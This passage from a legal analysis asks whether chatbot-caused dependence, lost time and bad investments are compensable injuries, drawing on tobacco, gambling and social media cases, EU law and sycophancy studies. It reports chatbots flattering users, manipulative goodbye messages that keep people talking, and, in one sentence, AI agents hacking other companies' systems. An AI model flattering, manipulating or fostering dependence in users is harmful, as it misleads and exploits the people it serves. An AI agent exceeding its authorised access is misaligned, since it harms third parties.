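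| Reputation | Brooks (lost credibility) | Mainly a matter for defamation, which requires a false statement about the plaintiff to someone else |
| Relationships | Brooks (withdrew from his family), Irwin (conflict with his family), Madden (came to believe her friends were not real) | No separate claim for the user, but may increase damages for a personal injury |

Defamation does not fit Brooks's case because he sent the embarrassing messages himself. For most of the other losses, the outcome depends on whether a mental breakdown counts as a personal injury. The *Restatement*'s rule on defective products refers to "physical harm", and its later volumes classify mental disturbance separately as emotional harm. Irwin's hospital records and diagnosis give him the best chance of persuading a court to treat the two alike. Brooks has a weaker case because he was not hospitalized, although he describes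 going without food and losing touch with reality, which is much more than ordinary distress. The lawyers seem aware of the problem, since they described all the plaintiffs as having "serious physical and mental health injuries" when they asked for a single judge.

All three rely on product liability, negligence and California's Unfair Competition Law, without a separate claim for infliction of distress. The plaintiffs probably left that claim out because they would have had to prove that OpenAI's conduct was outrageous. Paul Hebert, who filed a related suit in May 2026, included emotional distress claims. He alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025 (Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*). Ignoring a direct warning is closer to recklessness than releasing a model that flatters all its users.

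In response to Irwin's suit, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Good Morning America reported the company's claim that an October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Plaintiffs might use that figure to argue that a safer design was possible all along. California is unusual in allowing evidence of later improvements in strict product-liability cases.

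### How the three users compare

Ana's case is most like Madden's, since both allegedly spent money they could not afford to lose after a chatbot encouraged them. Madden can argue that her debts resulted from a mental illness, so a court could treat them as a consequence of an injury. Ana was well when she invested, so her loss is purely financial and her claim is weaker. She would do best to sue for misrepresentation and look for a specific false statement in the chatbot's replies, such as an invented figure for the size of her market.

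Ben loses about 91 hours a year, less than a third of what Brooks allegedly lost in three weeks. The more important difference is that Brooks can link his lost hours to a breakdown and a damaged career, while Ben has lost only time. No established tort covers lost time alone, so Ben would have to rely on unjust enrichment.

Carla has drifted away from her friends, much as Brooks says he withdrew from his family. Brooks can claim that withdrawal as part of a larger mental injury, but Carla has no illness and reports no distress. Her best chance in tort is to argue that dependence is itself an injury, as plaintiffs have argued with some success against social media companies.

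## Dependence as an injury in tobacco, gambling and social media cases

Companies have paid billions of dollars over addictive products, but nearly always for the cancer, debt or depression that followed the addiction. Carla has none of these, so she would have to persuade a court that dependence is itself an injury, which few plaintiffs have tried to do.

### Smokers in the United States

In the 1990s, smokers brought a national class action that the Fifth Circuit described in *Castano v. The American Tobacco Company* (1996) as a suit "solely for the injury of nicotine addiction". They accused the tobacco companies of hiding that nicotine is addictive and of adjusting the amount in cigarettes to keep people addicted. They wanted to represent every nicotine-dependent person in the country, with claims going back to 1943.

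The trial judge let the class go ahead on questions about the companies' conduct, but each smoker would still have had to prove separately that addiction had caused them emotional injury. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then broke up the class without deciding whether addiction is an injury. It thought that state laws probably differed too much, and that a "novel and wholly untested" theory was not ready for a class action covering millions of people.

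The plaintiffs in a Florida case, *Engle*, got much further with a narrower claim. The case began in 1994 with six smokers who, according to the law firm Carlton Fields (2003), said they were addicted and had medical problems ranging from cancer to sore throats. The class consisted of people with "diseases and medical conditions caused by their addiction to cigarettes that contain nicotine", so it excluded heavily addicted smokers in good health. Addiction was part of the causal link between the companies' conduct and the disease, and it helped to answer the companies' favourite argument, that people choose to smoke.

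In 1999 a jury found that nicotine is addictive, that cigarettes cause some of the diseases at issue, and that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew. It later awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of about 700,000 people. In *Engle v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (2006), the Supreme Court of Florida threw out that sum as excessive and ended the class action. But it kept most of the jury's findings, so class members who sued on their own within a year did not have to prove again that nicotine is addictive.

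Those people still had to prove that addiction was "a legal cause of the injuries alleged". Go Syfert's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Douglas*, a digest of later rulings, quotes this requirement from a 2013 decision in which the injury was Mrs Douglas's death. *Engle* would therefore help Carla only if her dependence led to a separate injury, such as diagnosed depression.

### Dependent smokers in Quebec

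In *Létourneau v. JTI-MacDonald Corp* (2015), Justice Brian Riordan of the Quebec Superior Court decided whether dependence alone can make a tobacco company liable. Cécilia Létourneau represented about 918,000 Quebec residents who were dependent on nicotine, whether or not they were ill. Riordan held that dependence on any substance is "degrading for any reasonable person" because it attacks personal freedom and dignity.

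Riordan relied on Juan Negrete, a doctor with long experience of tobacco dependence, who testified that being dependent is itself the main burden of smoking. The companies replied that Canada had more than twice as many ex-smokers as smokers. Riordan accepted that people can quit, but he understood the harm to be that nicotine made it harder for them to carry out a decision to quit.

The dependent smokers still received no compensation. They had asked for C$5,000 each, about C$4.6 billion in total, for losses such as humiliation at failing to quit, lower self-esteem and a greater risk of fatal disease. Riordan agreed that dependent smokers can suffer such losses, but he could not tell how many of the 918,000 had suffered each one, or how badly. Quebec law allowed a collective award only if he could establish the total with "sufficient accuracy". In the same trial he awarded C$6.9 billion,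 before interest, to smokers with cancer or emphysema.

The judge did order C$131 million in punitive damages for the dependent smokers, roughly C$130 each, but he refused to divide it among them because doing so would have cost too much. Tobacco Control Laws, an online collection of tobacco cases, reports that Quebec's appeals court upheld the judgment in 2019 with technical corrections.

This is the best precedent for Carla, but it would be hard to use in the United States. Riordan could rely on Quebec's charter of rights, which protects dignity against private companies as well as the state, and on a special statute that let tobacco plaintiffs prove causation from population studies. He also heard evidence that the most serious damage to a dependent smoker is the risk of an early death, and nobody alleges that Carla's chatbot exposes her to a similar risk.

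### Gamblers who would have lost anyway

American courts have mostly refused to make casinos protect gamblers from themselves. In *Merrill v. Trump Indiana* (2003), a compulsive gambler sued a casino for letting him in after he had asked it to keep him out. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected his claim, comparing him to a drinker who hurts himself after leaving a bar. Indiana law did not let such drinkers hold the bar liable.

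Indiana's highest court gave another reason in *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Kephart* (2010). Genevieve Kephart had lost $125,000 in one night, and alleged that the casino knew about her addiction and had lured her with a free room, food and drink. The court held that the state legislature had already dealt with the problem by regulating casinos and letting gamblers put themselves on an exclusion list. This reasoning applies less well to chatbots, because there is no comparable official list for people who want to stop talking to one, but the argument about personal choice applies fully.

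English judges have been slightly more generous. In June 2006, Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. An employee agreed but never put the bar in place, and Calvert lost about £2 million. CMS's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* explains that Mr Justice Briggs let him argue that the company had made his gambling disorder worse. If it had, the disorder would have counted as a psychiatric injury and the lost money as a result of it, so the usual restrictions on claims for purely financial loss would not have applied.

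According to The Irish Times' *Gambler loses case against bookmaker*, Briggs held that William Hill had no general duty to protect customers it knew to be problem gamblers, but had taken on a duty to Calvert by agreeing to his request to be barred. Because Calvert had asked for the bar himself, the objection that it would interfere with his freedom did not hold.

Calvert lost on causation. Briggs found that if William Hill had barred Calvert, he would have bet with other bookmakers and ruined himself anyway, perhaps more slowly. The Court of Appeal agreed, as the Inner Temple Library's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008) reports. William Hill had undertaken to stop him betting with it by telephone, not to stop him gambling altogether, so the judges could not ignore what he would have lost elsewhere.

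Lee Gibson, a landlord who lost more than £1.4 million through the betting exchange Betfair, also lost at trial. Psychiatrists agreed that his gambling disorder dated back to at least 2015. But he had hidden it, told Betfair he was comfortable with his spending, and shown that he owned enough property to cover his losses. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor should have known about his problem. It left open whether Betfair would otherwise have owed him a duty, and whether he would have gambled elsewhere if Betfair had stopped him.

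Both defences look weaker for the maker of a companion app. Gibson's problem was hard to spot in his betting records, whereas a user may tell her chatbot that she can't stop talking to it. Someone who wants to bet can use almost any bookmaker, but a user who has confided in one companion for a year may not want a different one. If Carla uses a general chatbot and would switch to a rival, *Calvert* is a serious obstacle to her claim.

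### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman for how they designed their platforms. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind and says it could influence thousands of others. The suit was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what the remaining cases are worth. Snap and TikTok settled with the plaintiff before the trial.

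The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in news reports, said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to Fortune (2026), she claimed that social media had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health problems, which included depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, videos that start automatically, and notifications that draw users back. They focused on design partly because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

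Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came from a turbulent home life, but the jurors could find for her without entirely rejecting that explanation. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked whether the company was negligent in "design or operation", and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." California's standard instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause.

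Five more questions concerned warnings. The jury found that YouTube knew or should have known that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors, that users would not realise this, and that its failure to warn was also a substantial factor in the harm. Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question; a California civil verdict requires nine.

| Damages | Meta | YouTube | Total |
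|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |

The YouTube form does not contain the word "addiction" or a definition of "harm". Some jurors may have wanted to compensate K.G.M. for being addicted, and others only for her depression. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes the harm as worse mental health and disrupted development. The verdict therefore shows that a jury will accept addictive design as the cause of a mental injury, but it is much weaker evidence that a jury would compensate someone who is addicted and otherwise well.

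### Later trials and the school districts

No appeals court appears to have reviewed the verdict by early December 2026. In late September, lawyers preparing for the next California bellwether trials disagreed over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). That evidence could help the companies because violence at home can explain a teenager's depression even if Instagram played no part.

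Similar suits are going ahead in federal court. In August the Ninth Circuit declined to hear an early appeal by Meta, saying that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not prevent people from suing (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta settled with nearly every state later that month.

School districts have tried to recover the costs of social media's effects on their students, such as counselling. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The result fits the state's earlier gas-leak ruling against local businesses. But a federal judge in California let similar claims by school districts largely proceed in 2024.

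The November decision suggests that in California's state courts only the chatbot's user is likely to have a claim. Carla's friends have lost her company, and her employer might say she comes to work tired, but their losses are even less direct than those of a school that has to hire a counsellor.

### What carries over to chatbots

Lawyers suing chatbot companies can reuse three parts of these cases:

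- Design choices. A chatbot's reply to "goodbye" and the reward signals in its training are decisions by the company, much like autoplay.
- Internal documents. Riordan found that Imperial Tobacco knew cigarettes were addictive, and he cited a 1976 memo which pointed out that even the industry's opponents were paying little attention to this. Chatbot companies' tests of what keeps users talking could play the same role.
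- Compulsive use. Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and neglected work are evidence of lost control whatever the product is, and a chatbot keeps a record of when people used it.

Chatbot replies are harder to fit into this comparison because they differ from user to user. Cigarettes of one brand are practically identical, so evidence about one smoker's cigarettes applies to everyone else's. With a companion chatbot, one user may get messages begging her to stay while another gets messages suggesting she ring her sister. This variation makes class actions harder. Individual plaintiffs may still benefit from the fact that the company's own software writes the replies, because Section 230 was meant to protect companies from liability for content that comes from someone else.

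Chatbots are also useful. The smokers in Quebec called cigarettes a "useless, toxic product", and few people would have missed anything about them except the nicotine. Carla's chatbot, by contrast, may help her with tax forms and job applications. A court would need to separate the features that foster dependence from the useful ones, but a patient and friendly manner may be useful and also foster dependence.

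The most awkward difference is that chatbot dependence has no recognised diagnosis. The lawyers in *Castano* based their class definition on the American Psychiatric Association's manual, and Riordan quoted its criteria for tobacco use disorder at length. Those criteria require significant impairment or distress and at least two of eleven symptoms within a year. Experts in a chatbot case would have to borrow criteria from gambling or gaming, and the company's experts would say they don't fit.

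Courts can also use a diagnosis to decide who counts as dependent. The companies in Quebec insisted that a doctor would have to examine each smoker, but Riordan used a rough threshold of at least 15 cigarettes a day over a period of years. Hours of use would not work as well for chatbots, because a heavy user may not be dependent.

But the lack of a diagnosis need not defeat a claim. The manual has no entry for social media addiction either, and K.G.M. won, although she could point to other mental health problems and Carla cannot. Gibson's trial judge looked beyond clinical criteria and used a definition from a British survey, under which gambling is a problem if it "compromises, disrupts or damages family, personal or recreational pursuits". If a court defined chatbot dependence in the same way, Carla's lapsed friendships would count.

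### Whether Carla's reliance is an injury

The best argument for Carla starts from Riordan's idea that dependence is a loss of control. Like a contented smoker, someone who can no longer easily decide how to spend her evenings is worse off even if she enjoys them. Other people can confirm that Carla's friendships have lapsed, so a court would not have to guess at her state of mind. Her happiness may not count for much if she has forgotten what the alternative was like. If the company designed the chatbot to discourage her from leaving, it can hardly use the fact that she stayed as proof that she wanted to.

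Carla's claim is weaker in some respects. She has never tried to cut down, so nobody knows whether she has lost any control. Riordan's smokers had a daily habit that lasted for years, and he had medical evidence of what nicotine does to the brain. People also neglect their friends when they fall in love or train for a marathon, and they are not considered injured under the law. Riordan's statement about dependence on any substance would cover coffee if taken literally. Carla might also have spent the same evenings with another chatbot or watching television, and she would then lose for the same reason as Calvert.

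On the present facts the case against her is stronger, mainly because her lack of control is only a guess. Her case would be stronger if she had tried several times to cut back to half an hour and failed, and stronger still if she had asked the company to lock her out after an hour and it had agreed but done nothing. She could then argue, as Calvert did, that the company had taken on a duty to her. On those facts, a court might well accept her dependence as an injury. Valuing that injury in money would be harder, since even the Quebec smokers, who won on the principle, received no compensation.

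## Psychological and non-material damage in European law

European law compensates people for distress more readily than American law does, but each main EU law sets its own condition. Four of these laws could matter to Ana, Ben and Carla if they lived in Germany, for example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive limits how businesses may influence consumers.

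| Instrument | Key words | Must someone be worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "material or non-material damage" | Yes, but slight distress can be enough |
| Product Liability Directive | "medically recognised damage to psychological health" | Yes, and ordinary distress is not enough |
| AI Act | "significant harm" | Not if such harm is reasonably likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise" | No |

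### Compensation for negative feelings

Österreichische Post, Austria's postal service, used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings so that parties could target their advertising. The company guessed that one man favoured a particular party. It never shared the guess, but he had not consented to it and found it insulting. He sued for €1,000, citing upset, lost trust and a feeling of exposure.

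In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also prove damage and show that the breach caused it. But the Court held that national judges cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *TransUnion*, by contrast, the 6,332 people whose terrorist alerts had stayed in the company's files had no standing to claim damages in US federal court.

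Later rulings clarified which feelings count. After hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court accepted in 2023 that fear of misuse can be damage if it is well founded. A month later it rejected a purely hypothetical fear after a shop had given a man's paperwork to another customer and got it back within half an hour. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone he knew. The Court held that annoyance can qualify if the person proves both the feeling and its negative consequences.

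Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more generous to claimants in November 2024. Strangers had used a Facebook search feature to match phone numbers with profiles, and in 2021 the data of about 533 million users appeared online. The court held that even a brief loss of control over personal data is damage, and that claimants need not prove misuse or distress. It suggested about €100 in compensation.

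None of this helps Ben unless the company breached the GDPR. A sad goodbye that the app sends to everyone probably isn't a breach. If the app tailors its goodbyes to what he has confided about his loneliness, the company needs a legal basis for using his data that way, and general terms of service may not provide one. The German ruling is not a close match because his data never reached a stranger, so he would do better to claim for his annoyance. If a court valued that at €100 too, he would be unlikely to sue alone. But EU law lets consumer organisations bring collective claims, and if a million users were each awarded €100, the company would owe €100 million.

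Regulators can act without proving damage to anyone. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million, according to a report by a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po and BEUC, the European consumer federation. The authority objected to the lack of a legal basis for using people's data, a poor privacy policy and weak age checks. It did not penalise Luka for making users dependent.

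### Product liability and recognised illness

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a mental breakdown counts as a personal injury if the damage is "medically recognised". In the American suits against OpenAI, whether it counts is still an open question. The directive's preamble describes such damage as affecting a person's general health and possibly requiring treatment, and refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Jacob Irwin, the Wisconsin man who spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, would probably meet this condition because he has a diagnosis. Carla would not, because she has no illness and the ICD has no entry for chatbot dependence.

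Ana's lost investment does not count either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, in connection with AI agents, that the directive makes a company liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money alone. If a defect in the chatbot caused Ana to become clinically depressed, she could claim for the depression and the income she lost because of it, but probably not for the investment.

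A company could also argue that information, rather than a defective product, caused the harm. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software but still excludes information. A plaintiff like Irwin would therefore argue that the way the company trained its model caused the harm, while the company would attribute it to the chatbot's words, much as in the *Garcia* case in Florida.

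The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Chatbot makers replace their models so often that most chatbots will probably come under the directive soon.

Member states must write the directive into national law, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries as having drafts. Germany was among those twelve, but its parliament passed the law in October, and the law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Member states may not set stricter or looser rules unless the directive allows it.

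Plaintiffs may benefit most from the new rules on proof. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains that plaintiffs can get access to the company's evidence, and that courts can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage unless the company rebuts the presumption. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the plaintiff shows that it is likely. The European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that business leaders and lawyers at a meeting in Brussels in March warned that inconsistent national laws could increase litigation.

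### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. An authority enforcing it must establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
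4. The decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require that a company meant to manipulate people, but the Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret it more broadly. According to the BEUC report, the guidelines take the word to refer to the product's intended use rather than the developer's intent. The guidelines also mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because human feedback rewards them. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes something similar. A company that had taken sensible precautions would still have a good defence.

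Ben's app clearly changes what he does, since he stays longer than he intended. The company would say he makes an informed decision because he knows what the messages are for. But the Act's preamble also covers people who are aware of a technique and still can't resist it. In Ana's case, praise for a weak plan may just be a bad answer, so an authority would need evidence that the chatbot flatters users systematically.

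Ben's case would probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. The guidelines count psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm. They tell authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether small effects accumulate. Ana's $20,000 would probably qualify. Ben's fifteen minutes a day might qualify only if an authority gave a lot of weight to accumulation. The guidelines do discuss a companion app that makes users emotionally attached and encourages addiction-like behaviour, but the harms they mention include suicidal behaviour.

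A separate ban covers AI that takes advantage of people because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. BEUC's report criticises the ban for leaving out loneliness and grief, although companion apps appeal most to lonely and grieving people. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, add that some vulnerabilities develop during the relationship with the chatbot. Carla, for example, may have been content and sociable when she first opened hers. They argue that the Act fits companion chatbots badly because the harms are gradual and often unintended. They also point out that most documented interactions are harmless and that many users feel less lonely.

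A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have fined a chatbot company for breaking either one by early December 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other companies' systems.

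The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is a weak answer for someone in Ana's position, because fines under the Act go to the authorities.

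### Unfair practices without a loss

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a company's single mistake with one customer can be an unfair practice. A Hungarian man who wanted to cancel his cable television had asked the company, UPC, which period his last bill covered. UPC gave him the wrong date, and he paid two providers at once, which cost him less than €20. The Court held that it did not matter that the sum was tiny, that nobody else was affected, or that the man could have found out the right date himself. Under the FTC's unfairness test, the size of the loss and his chance to avoid it would both have counted against him.

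Under the general test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. If the practice is aimed at a vulnerable group, the test is applied to the average member of that group. The directive separately bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", defined as using a position of power to put pressure on a consumer.

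Ben buys nothing, so his case depends on whether staying in a conversation is a transactional decision. The Court of Justice has held that even entering a shop counts, and the Commission's 2021 guidance, which does not bind judges, extends this to continuing to use an online service. On that reading, Ben's complaint fits the test well. A consumer authority could ask the company how many users say goodbye and then stay. If many do, it could order the company to stop sending the messages, and it would not need to put a monetary value on any user's lost time.

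The directive would cover Ana's decision to use the chatbot or pay for a subscription, which advertising that oversold its advice could have distorted. But when she signed a lease for her business, she was probably no longer acting as a consumer and so not protected by the directive.

Authorities have used this law against a chatbot company at least once. In 2025 Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. People who want compensation still have to prove damage, because the directive gives a right to compensation only to consumers harmed by an unfair practice.

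### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) justifies the change partly by citing risks to consumers' "mental and physical wellbeing". The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the text may change a good deal. The regulation would apply only a year after entering into force.

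The proposal would help Ben by confirming that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the misfortune or circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary loneliness might not qualify. The proposal would also help him by banning manipulative interfaces on any business's website or app, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.

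Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including some AI interactions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser at the digital-rights group EDRi, objects that companies would mostly just have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

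An off switch would help Ben, who already knows the messages annoy him. It would help Carla less, because she is happy with her chatbot and has no reason to look for the setting.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. An estimate made to support a proposal carries much less weight than a court ruling, but it shows that regulators can assign a monetary value to lost time.

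The proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would give children stronger protection. Chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and in most cases could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, doubts that companies can predict when attachment will turn into dependence, and notes that a chatbot with no memory might miss that a child had mentioned suicide the night before. The Act's protections would not apply to Carla, who is an adult.

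### Whether dependence should count by itself

The BEUC report argues that when a chatbot manipulates people's emotions or makes them dependent, the mental harm should count under the AI Act "without the prerequisite of physical harm". It tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency, so a company can block dangerous content without preventing dependency. The report also calls for an EU liability regime that compensates psychological damage and makes it easier to prove.

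BEUC's argument is stronger than its wording. Neither the AI Act nor the guidelines require physical harm, but the harm must be "significant", and few cases show how much psychological harm is enough. An amendment stating that lasting dependence is significant harm would do what BEUC wants, but it would have to define dependence in a way that excludes people who merely enjoy talking to a chatbot.

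Industry mostly objects to new digital rules in general, partly on the grounds that the EU already has enough of them. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an article arguing that existing consumer, data and online platform laws at least partly cover many of the practices in question. That argument is fair for Ben's goodbyes, which an authority could probably challenge today, but weak for dependence, which none of the existing laws clearly treats as harm. Corporate Europe Observatory (2026), which monitors lobbying, accuses large technology companies of trying to weaken or stop the Digital Fairness Act to protect their business models.

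### How the three would do in Germany

Ana would be little better off in Germany, where tort law generally protects health and property but not money as such, much like the American economic loss rule. German law makes an exception for losses caused by breaking a law meant to protect individuals. She could argue that the AI Act's manipulation ban is such a law, but no court appears to have decided this. She would have a simpler claim in France, where the general rule on fault also covers purely financial loss. In either country she would have to prove that the chatbot's praise caused her to invest, which is harder because her brother-in-law was also enthusiastic.

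Ben gains the most. In the United States his standing in federal court is doubtful, and the FTC would have to show that lost evenings are a substantial injury. In Germany a consumer organisation could ask a court to stop the messages without proving that he lost anything, and he might get a small sum if the app had misused what he told it.

Carla's legal position is only slightly better. She could complain if her chatbot had discouraged her from seeing her friends, or if the company had misused her data. If she simply came to prefer spending time with the chatbot, no EU law gives her a claim. The Product Liability Directive would require a diagnosis, so it is stricter on this point than the Quebec judge who accepted that dependence alone could injure healthy smokers.

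## What studies have measured in chatbot users

Researchers have run trials on thousands of chatbot users, and the results give some idea of how common cases like Ana's, Ben's and Carla's might be. The studies measure four kinds of outcome. An attitude is what people say they think, feel or intend, and a behaviour is what they do. A symptom is a change in health or well-being, including loneliness, which researchers usually measure with a standard questionnaire. A loss is something a person no longer has, such as money, a job, a friendship or a skill. Courts mostly look for a symptom or a loss, but most studies measure attitudes and behaviour.

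### Flattery and judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the best-known experiments on sycophancy. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that they endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

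In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side gave themselves ratings about 25% higher for being in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who only imagined being in a conflict.

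These outcomes are attitudes. The researchers came closest to measuring behaviour in an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. 75% of people with the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. That is a large gap, but the letters were written for an experiment, so they don't show whether participants would apologise to a friend in real life.

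Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", which supports Ana's argument that the praise looked like an independent opinion. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, which is discouraging because many state laws rely on this disclosure.

The main weakness is that the flattering chatbot was compared with one that disapproved of the user, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered using a neutral chatbot for the comparison, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

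For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, divided among a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because flattery could do damage.

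By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, at 0.20 times the typical spread of scores (*d* = 0.20). A randomly chosen person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person with the flattering one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

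Flattery also made people almost as inclined to take their problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as before, their well-being was no different, and they were no less willing to admit they might be wrong. The trial found no sign of a change in behaviour like Carla's lapsed friendships.

In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral chatbot did. This suggests that some of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the criticism. The finding would also weaken a claim like Ana's if a court compared her chatbot with a neutral one instead of a frank one.

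Both teams used models that companies have since replaced, so the 49% and 51% figures do not apply to the chatbots of late 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues cite newer evidence from real use, a 2026 Anthropic study of tens of thousands of conversations. In that study, flattery was most common in relationship advice, and users sometimes pushed the model towards it.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the user discussions analysed raised serious concerns about ChatGPT's flattery. Some people lost faith in their own work after realising that the praise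 meant nothing, while others valued the support.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

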